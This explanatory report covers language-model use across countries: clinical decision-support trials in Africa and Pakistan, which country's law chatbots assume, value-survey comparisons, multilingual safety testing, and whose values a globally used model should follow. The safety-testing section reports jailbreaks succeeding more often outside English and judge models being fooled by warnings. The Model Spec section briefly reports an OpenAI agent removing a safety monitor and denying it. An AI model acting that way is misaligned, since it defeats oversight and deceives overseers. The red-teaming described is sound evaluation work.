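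A good test in medicine comes from Rwanda. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 community health workers to record questions about typical patients in Kinyarwanda, the national language, and collected 5,609 usable questions. Rwandan general practitioners and senior nurses answered them, as did five models (Gemini 2 Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B). Experts then rated the answers to 506 of the questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including understanding of the local context.

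Gemini 2 Flash and GPT-4o had the highest average scores, at 4.49 and 4.48. The general practitioners averaged 0.83 points lower than Gemini. Four of the models scored only about 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English and still beat the clinicians, but Meditron-70B, a specialized medical model, produced unusable answers. A model's reply cost less than half a cent, compared with $5.43 for a general practitioner's, although consulting fees probably inflated the cost of the practitioners' replies.

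The comparison favors the models in two ways. The raters seemed to prefer long, structured answers, and the clinicians wrote short ones that left things out. Nurses had also removed 1,534 questions, including those with too little information for a sound reply, though a village health worker may well ask such questions.

A randomized trial in Pakistan tested GPT-4o with 58 licensed physicians, according to LUMS, the university whose researchers led it. Physicians who used the model scored 71% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those who used conventional resources. All of them had first been trained to use such models, according to the preprint *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. Doctors without that training might gain less.

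### Which country's rules does a model use?

Many people don't say where they live when they ask about taxes or benefits. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven models on 60 short prompts that named no country, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". Four models came from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Each model received every prompt in both English and Chinese.

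The researchers also varied the system prompt, the instructions a company adds to its app, which users usually don't see. They added nothing in one version, asked for a helpful, concise answer in another, and told the model to give only one answer in the third. A bilingual annotator then recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 replies used.

| Models developed in | Language of the prompt | No added instruction: US rules | No added instruction: Chinese rules | Only one answer allowed: US rules | Only one answer allowed: Chinese rules |
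|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 29% | 0.4% | 70% | 1% |
| United States | Chinese | 1% | 43% | 0% | 59% |
| China | English | 16% | 8% | 81% | 1% |
| China | Chinese | 1% | 62% | 6% | 46% |

The language of the prompt mattered more than the developer's location. Suppose a Chinese-speaking worker in Toronto loses her job and asks about unemployment insurance. She may get a description of China's scheme if she writes in Chinese, or of the American one if she writes in English, and neither would tell her what she can claim in Canada.

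Without added instructions, most replies to the English prompts compared several countries or kept to general principles, which is less helpful but also less likely to mislead. An instruction to give one answer eliminated most of these cautious replies. A company that tells its chatbot to sound direct could therefore cause it to apply the wrong country's law more often. Across all three versions, GPT-5.4 used US rules in 25% of its English replies, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 54%.

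These percentages don't measure how often real users get the wrong law. The prompts were bare phrases, while a real question may mention pounds, a city or a government office, and the user can correct the model in the next message. The test covered only two languages, so it can't show what happens to someone who writes in Spanish or Swahili. Wang and Suresh also could not separate the effect of the training text from that of the developers' later adjustments. One likely cause is that English text on the web comes disproportionately from the United States.

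They recommend that a model ask where the user lives or state at the start which country its answer covers. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how well models answer requests for information, uses a similar standard. A reply loses marks if it treats American agencies, dollar amounts or employment rules as the norm when nothing in the question points to the United States, unless it says prominently that the information is American or tells the user to check local rules.

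### Comparing models with national surveys

A model also needs some set of values to advise on a divorce or on care for an aging parent. GlobalOpinionQA, a 2023 set of survey questions, was an early tool for comparing models' opinions with those of people in different countries. By default, the models' answers most resembled opinions in the United States and parts of Western Europe.

Many later studies use the World Values Survey. Its latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). Researchers can ask a model the same questions and compare its answers with each country's. Some place the results on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other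 from concern with survival to self-expression. A country's position is the average of its people's answers on ten subjects, including trust, religion and abortion.

A model's place on this map is less stable than a country's. Wang and Suresh cite experiments in which small changes in a prompt's wording or format distorted the results, so they avoided asking models for opinions at all. Survey answers are also weak evidence of the advice a model will give, because a model that rates divorce as justifiable may still urge every unhappy spouse who asks for help to stay.

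Another approach is to tell the model to answer as someone from a given country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests whether naming a country moves a model's answers toward that country's survey results. It puts 101 questions to four models (Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6), with 13 combinations of country and language. The questions for Britain, Kenya and the United States are all in English, so the researchers can separate the effect of the country from that of the language.

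Even a model whose answers shift in the right direction may produce a stereotype. Suppose 60% of people surveyed in a country think divorce is justifiable and 40% don't. A model that always answers "justifiable" gives the majority view and leaves out the other 40%. If it gave that answer 60% of the time, it would match the survey, but a user who asks for advice would still get one of the two views more or less at random. The stereotype may also be out of date. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) found that models represent differences between countries better than they represent how a country's values change.

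### Safeguards in ten languages

Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as help with a violent crime, but a model that refuses a request in English may answer it in another language. Government AI safety institutes and similar offices representing nine participants, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, tested this together in early 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

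The institutes translated prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime and intellectual property from English or Japanese. They added "jailbreaks", attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. People who knew each language then judged whether the replies were relevant and avoided enabling harm. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. The report doesn't identify which model got which score. Scores in most languages were slightly lower than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English score.

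Some gaps are larger than the averages suggest. Jailbreaks worked best outside English, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model gave an acceptable reply only about half the time. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in a single category. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

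The institutes also used a third model to judge the replies, since human judges are slow and expensive. Its verdicts differed from the human ones in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15.0% of Telugu ones. Often the judging model accepted a reply because it began with a warning, even though the harmful information followed. A company that relies on such a judge may therefore overestimate how safe its model is in some languages.

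Translated prompts can also carry over legal assumptions that don't hold in another country. The Canadian team wrote its prompts in Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the replies from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the model to break the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada on January 1, 2016, so the request was harmless there and a refusal would have been a mistake.

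Singapore has tried to avoid this problem by starting from local concerns. In late 2024, its media regulator and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran a "red teaming" exercise, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes how they looked for harms specific to each culture. The exercise covered ten Asia-Pacific languages and nine countries, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026).

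Both sets of results are for models that are now old. The institutes' network published another joint exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later ones.

### An assistant for clinics in Nairobi

The most detailed evidence from daily use comes from Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda adapted GPT-4o to this work in a tool called AI Consult.

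In the first version, from February 2024, officers had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. In the version from January 2025, the model checks the electronic record whenever the officer finishes a section, such as the diagnosis, but the officer still makes every decision. A green mark means no concern, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red alert stays on the screen until the officer acknowledges it.

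Penda's staff adapted the model through its prompt instead of retraining it. They added local context, a summary of Kenyan guidelines, and examples of each alert color, then made adjustments as officers used the tool. Missing vital signs led to a red alert. Gaps in the patient's history did too at first, but staff relaxed that rule because officers would have had to change their note-taking too much. They also stopped the model from asking for tests that the clinics couldn't do. When replies became slow, engineers rewrote the software to bring the average wait below three seconds.

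From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. The error rates below are approximate and are calculated from the reductions and "numbers needed to treat" that the study reports for March and April.

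| Part of the visit | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with the tool | Relative reduction | Relative reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Officers were ignoring many red alerts, so Penda sent experienced colleagues to coach them and showed each officer how they compared with others. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell from 35–40% to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group. Penda had also adjusted the alerts and made the software faster during the first month, so the effect of the coaching can't be separated from the effect of those changes.

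Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a gap that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer. Penda's safety reports included no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. They also saw only the written notes, and a tool that prompts for missing details could improve the notes more than the care.

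### A trial that followed the patients

A later trial in the same network measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which again used GPT-4o. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them after 3 and 14 days. They counted a treatment as having failed if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had suffered from a missed diagnosis.

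Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was probably too much to expect in clinics that already had regular audits.

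When officers had the tool, the notes improved again, and experts were more likely to rate the diagnosis and the treatment plan as appropriate. But the tool made no clear difference to the treatment of high blood pressure, to malnutrition diagnoses in children or to the share of feverish patients who received antibiotics. The model cost about $0.04 per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15.

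A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. The panel considered the officers' decisions on whether to follow it unjustified in 72% of cases. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason why better advice helped patients so little.

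Averages can also hide rare successes. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer at Penda heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest and credits the tool with prompting a referral. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. A few cases like this could matter a lot to the families without changing a failure rate of 2%. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest drop in deaths and hospital stays.

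### When the judge has seen the patient

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether better notes mean better care. They had 21 community health workers examine 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each patient, the worker wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the worker's two plans without being told which was which.

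The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. But the physicians found errors in about 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. Slightly fewer revised plans left out a needed drug, but unnecessary tests became more common overall. The workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more for anemia and urinary infections, and they did not find more people with any of the three conditions.

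Academic doctors who read only the records reached a more favorable conclusion. For a selected group of 59 patients, they found errors in 63% of the original plans and 48% of the revised ones. The physicians who had met the same patients found errors in 93% of the original plans and 90% of the revised ones, a drop that could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure, and the academic doctors may have been right about its long-term risks. Even so, the disagreement is a reason to be careful with the first Penda study, which also relied on reviewers who read notes.

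The health workers were supposed to filter out bad advice, but they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the suggestions that brought their plans closer to the physician's. This is a problem for any clinic that counts on a person to catch the model's mistakes, especially if the clinic bought the model because its staff lacked training.

A newer model might give better advice. OpenAI reports that scores on HealthBench, its own test of health answers, doubled between GPT-4o and o3, a model released too late for Penda's first study. None of these clinic studies tested the models on sale in late 2026. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* describes a newer Rwandan trial in which a phone records the conversation with the patient and a model suggests a diagnosis, a treatment and whether to refer the patient. The recording could capture details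 that a health worker hears but doesn't write down.

Penda's software can also run on a different model with little extra work, because all the local adaptation is in the prompt. But staff tuned the red and yellow alerts by watching how GPT-4o responded to that prompt. Another model could raise more or fewer alerts for the same patients, so Penda would have to recheck the thresholds before its officers relied on them.

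## Whose law and values should a model used worldwide follow?

Penda's staff could write Kenyan guidelines into a prompt because the clinics and their patients wanted much the same thing. More local information doesn't help when people disagree about what the model should do. AI researchers use the word "alignment" to mean making a model act on intended goals and values, but that definition leaves open whose goals and values those should be.

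Suppose a court officer has 40 people in custody and 15 places in the jail. The officer gives a language model their files and the country's detention law, and asks it to rank the people for the judge. The law lets judges detain people who are likely to miss their trial. It also lets them detain members of unregistered religious groups as a danger to public order. Tomas, accused of theft, has missed two hearings. Leila, accused of trespassing, has never missed one, but she belongs to an unregistered church. In its published principles, the model's developer rejects detaining people for their religion.

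The model could apply the company's principles, obey the local law, or adopt the values its users choose. A country could also build its own model.

### One set of principles for every country

Under the first approach, the model uses local facts and rules but keeps the same basic limits everywhere. Defenders of this approach argue that Leila's protection from persecution shouldn't depend on which government she lives under. Outsiders can also check one public document more easily than two hundred.

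OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, comes close to this view. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, contains "red-line principles" for every deployment. These rule out helping with persecution or mass surveillance, and any use for "targeted or scaled exclusion". The *Model Spec* also ranks instructions by authority.

| Level | Example | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
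| Root | No hateful content about a religious group | Nobody |
| System | Stay within applicable law, consistent with the red lines | OpenAI |
| Developer | A shop's chatbot may not offer free shipping | OpenAI, or the shop that wrote the rule |
| User | No gratuitous insults | The user or the app's developer, by asking explicitly |
| Guideline | No swearing | The user or the app's developer, even by implication |

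In the court, the company that supplies the software is the developer and the officer is the user. Neither can override a red line. Leila has no level of authority, because the model should treat the contents of an attached file as information, not instructions. She depends entirely on the rules OpenAI wrote to protect third parties.

In one of the document's examples, a user asks for a list of reasons to put Christians in camps. The model should refuse, but may offer to explain the history of religious persecution. A model that followed this example would presumably refuse to use Leila's church as a reason to rank her above Tomas. It could still explain the detention law and rank all 40 people by missed hearings, as long as it told the officer it had left religion out.

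The drawback of this compromise is that the officer can add religion back by hand after the model has done the rest of the work. The model could avoid helping by refusing the whole task, but then the judge might never see a clear summary of Leila's perfect attendance.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. The new version asks models to be faithful to what people intend, to minimize harm, to be honest and open, to respect people's agency and to act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attention to everyone a model's actions affect, which would cover Leila. It also includes following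 relevant social and professional norms, which a court officer might cite in favor of the local law.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found the red lines unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. The older example about camps has the same weakness. Mexico's mandatory detention, for example, violates a human rights treaty, but few people would call it persecution. If a Mexican official asked a model to help sort such cases, the red lines would not clearly settle whether the model should agree.

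Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution*, which the company published for its model in January 2026, has a few absolute prohibitions, mainly against catastrophes such as mass-casualty weapons. None of them would cover a request to rank 40 detainees. In such cases, Anthropic asks Claude to act as a conscientious professional would, even when the law permits something terrible. This may give better answers than a fixed list in cases nobody foresaw, but a court or a defense lawyer would find the answers harder to predict.

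Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, a week before the October update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

### Values chosen by companies nobody elected

Leila's country didn't choose OpenAI or Anthropic to decide which of its laws a model may help to carry out. The companies answer this objection partly by being open. OpenAI publishes its rules and asks the public where they disagree. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also argues against having models choose which instructions to follow based on the company's own view of what is good for society. But a red line also reflects the company's view of what is good for society, even if many people share that view.

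The legal scholar Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, credits Anthropic with unusual transparency. He notes that Anthropic even discloses in the document that its own interests generally take precedence over users'. But publishing a rule doesn't give outsiders a say in it. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, agrees that Anthropic should be able to amend the text easily at this stage, but objects that the text doesn't settle who has to approve a change.

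Governments could try to write the rules themselves. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, Frazier (2026) writes that the constitutional protection of free speech would be an obstacle in the United States, although he thinks intervening in the documents that contain these rules would affect a model's values the most. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance on how to write such a document, and they list eight open problems.

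A defender of common principles can also reply that doing whatever the officer asks isn't neutral. If the model ranks Leila first, its developer has helped to jail her. A short list of limits that overlaps with treaties most states have joined is also much easier to justify than a company's full set of opinions on family, religion and politics. This reply supports a ban on helping with persecution more strongly than it supports a company that wants its model to discourage arranged marriages.

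### Obedience to the law that applies

Some legal scholars would rather have models follow the law, which public institutions make and courts interpret. The best-known proposal is *Law-Following AI* (2025) by O'Keefe and colleagues. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarizes it, developers should design advanced AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would benefit the people the agents work for.

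The argument starts from the law on human agents, such as employees. If a manager orders a clerk to forge a signature, the clerk must refuse and may go to prison for obeying. The law assumes that every agent keeps an "independent obligation to follow the law", which prevents employers from profiting by having someone else do the harm. Software that obeys any order would remove this safeguard, because the manager could get the forgery without finding a person willing to risk prison.

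This approach would work well if the officer were breaking the country's own law. For example, the constitution might protect religious minorities, or the statute might require a court to find a particular church dangerous before anyone can use membership against a detainee. The model could then refuse for reasons that local judges accept, and the officer would have little basis for objecting that it was imposing foreign values.

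But if the statute is valid, ranking Leila first is legal, and a duty to refuse illegal acts doesn't help her. Critics object that a law-abiding model would serve repressive governments. O'Keefe and colleagues' core proposal doesn't require that, because a model can have a duty not to break the law without having a duty to do everything the law allows. Similarly, a human clerk may resign rather than draw up the list. But a model that declines some lawful requests needs another source of values to decide which ones, which returns the debate to whether it should follow the company's principles or someone else's.

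It can also be hard to tell which law applies. The developer may be in California and the officer on another continent, and even within one country, laws may conflict with each other. Telling a model to "follow Mexican law" on mandatory detention, for instance, leaves open whether it should follow the constitution or the Inter-American Court's rulings.

Laws written for people may also fit AI poorly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that an action can be harmless when a person does it but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, the drafters of a statute may have let officers look up whether a suspect belongs to an unregistered church because they assumed each search would take an hour. A model could check everyone in the city overnight without breaking the statute. Many offenses also depend on intent, a concept courts can't easily apply to software. *Superintelligence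 and Law* (2026) describes whether and why AI agents should obey the law as questions for an emerging field.

Under OpenAI's 2025 document, a model should work within applicable local law only as far as OpenAI's own red lines allow, and it may add context or refuse in order to uphold them. So the model should refuse to rank Leila by religion, even though the statute permits the ranking. Mowshowitz found that the 2026 version puts more emphasis on preventing violations of applicable laws as a purpose of the highest-level rules, and thought this change was for the worse. If a country made it an offense for a supplier to refuse a court's request, OpenAI would have to break that law, give up the red line or leave the country.

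### Values that users and communities can steer

Most disagreements about values are less serious than Leila's case and may not need a single answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Sorensen and colleagues, describes three ways for a model to accommodate different values: it can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective when asked, or give answers that match the spread of opinion in a population.

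In a later paper, *Modular Pluralism* (2024), Feng, Sorensen and colleagues connect a large model to several smaller ones, each trained on text from a particular community. The large model uses the smaller models' comments when it writes its reply. If the large model represents a community badly, that community could add its own small model, which costs far less than retraining the large one.

These methods suit someone who wants advice on caring for an aging parent much better than they suit the court. A balanced account of the arguments for and against religious detention wouldn't give the officer a ranking. If the model matched public opinion in a country where 80% of people distrust Leila's church, it would work against her most of the time. If the court can steer the model, it can tell the model to apply the statute, and Leila can't steer it because she isn't the user. Her church could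 in principle contribute one of the small models, but a government that refuses to register the church is unlikely to let its courts consult that model.

Supporters of steering therefore usually accept outer limits, and the practical debate is mostly about how much steering to allow within them. OpenAI allows a fair amount. Constantin reports that most rules in the 2026 document are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

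### Versions for particular countries

A government may also want to steer a model on behalf of everyone in the country. OpenAI for Countries, the company's program for governments, aimed for ten projects with countries or regions in its first phase and promised AI suited to the needs of each. When the program launched, Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) listed how much customization OpenAI would allow as one of the big open questions.

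OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows localization to affect ChatGPT's language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. A pilot for students in Estonia adapts ChatGPT to the local curriculum and teaching methods. If a law requires OpenAI to remove something, the company must tell the user in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it.

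A project in the United Arab Emirates is a harder test of these limits. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* describes a planned version that would be fluent in the local dialect and restrict content in line with Emirati law and social values. It cites a report by the news site Semafor in which one person involved said a key goal was for the chatbot to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy’s." A chatbot with that goal could hardly avoid changing the balance of facts it presents. However, the claim comes from one unnamed person, and OpenAI planned to keep offering its standard version in the country, adjusted only where the law affected it.

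The promises about facts and disclosure cover products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. Under the 2025 document, OpenAI encourages companies that build their own software on its models to follow the same principles, but doesn't require it, since the principles may not make sense in every case. A court would probably use software built by one of these companies. The red lines would still apply, but Leila's lawyer might have no way to learn that the software had left something out of her summary.

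### A separate model for each country

A country that distrusts foreign companies can build its own model. Its parliament could debate the model's values, and its courts could order changes. A company abroad couldn't withdraw the model or rewrite its principles. Developers who know the country would also be more likely to notice, for example, that a surname reveals someone's caste.

The usual objection to a country building its own model is cost. OpenAI writes that only a few countries can develop the most advanced models, and that most would do better to adapt an existing one. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but eWeek also describes building such models from scratch as extremely costly, even for a country as rich as the Emirates. But a court may not need the most advanced model to summarize 40 files, and a government can cheaply retrain an open-weight model, which anyone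 can download.

Even a country's own model could assume foreign rules if it were trained largely on foreign text. The Chinese-made models often assumed foreign rules when Wang and Suresh questioned them in English.

For Leila, a national model would probably be the worst option, because the government that passed the detention law would also control the software, and no outside company could refuse to produce the ranking. A foreign company's refusal, though, may only delay the ranking, since the officer can switch to a model that complies or do the work by hand. This weakens the case for red lines as protection for Leila, but the company still has a reason to refuse, just as a doctor may refuse to take part in an execution that will go ahead anyway.

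National models look better when the foreign company is the one in the wrong. A company might misunderstand the local system and treat an ordinary request from a fair court as persecution, or it might drop a protection that the country considers essential. For instance, an American company that considered Maryland's ventilator rule reasonable could build it into a model used worldwide, including in Germany, where the constitutional court has rejected ranking patients by long-term survival.

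### The same mistake in many offices

Institutions that use the same model share its errors. Suppose 1,000 detainees' files each contain a serious mistake, such as another person's conviction. A court officer overlooks the mistake in 10% of the files, and a defense lawyer who checks the same files independently also overlooks 10%. Both miss it in about 10 files. If they instead rely on the same model, and it overlooks the mistake in 100 files, each is as accurate as before, but the lawyer may miss the same 100 mistakes as the officer.

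Buying models from two companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make similar errors even when different companies had built them.

Errors of principle spread in the same way. Courts that share the PSA at least write their own grids, but if a developer changes how a general-purpose model handles requests about detention, the change can reach courts in dozens of countries on the same day. A correction can reach them just as quickly, which is an advantage over a paper manual that nobody updates. But someone has to notice the error first, which is harder when no nearby court does things differently.

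This is an argument for keeping some variety, whichever values a model follows. The defense could use a different model from the court's, or a person could review a random sample of files without seeing any model's answer.

### What carries over from older tools

A test in one setting is weak evidence about another, whether it tests a risk score or a model's refusals. A developer may have shown that its model refuses to rank people by religion when asked in English, but the government safety institutes found that attempts to trick a model worked best in other languages. Someone therefore has to test the officer's actual request in the officer's language, with the real statute attached.

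Part of this test is easier than validating a risk score because it doesn't require waiting for outcomes. A tester can give the model Leila's file twice, with and without the mention of her church, and see whether her ranking changes. If it does, religion affects the result. If it doesn't, the tester should still try changing her name and address, since either could reveal her religion.

Setting a threshold also remains a policy choice. The officer's jail has 15 places, so the judge may treat the top 15 names as the ones to detain. If the government built ten more places, ten more people could go to jail, even if the law and people's behavior stayed the same. A vaguer prompt, such as "flag anyone who seems dangerous", leaves the model to set the threshold, and the court may never learn what it was.

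General-purpose models are easier to adapt to local law than the older tools. If a law erases convictions after five years, someone has to rewrite the PSA's formula to account for it, while a language model can read the law and immediately ignore the older convictions. It can also apply the local definition of a missed hearing, or point out that the statute requires a written reason for each detention.

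But a statute doesn't include data on how many people miss their hearings. Even defendants with the same PSA score missed hearings at very different rates across courts. If the officer asks for Tomas's risk as a percentage, the model may well give one, but without local records it has no sound basis for the number. The court could add its own figures to the prompt if someone has tracked released defendants and counted how many missed hearings. But if the court had jailed every known member of Leila's church, it would have no figures on released members to use in her case.
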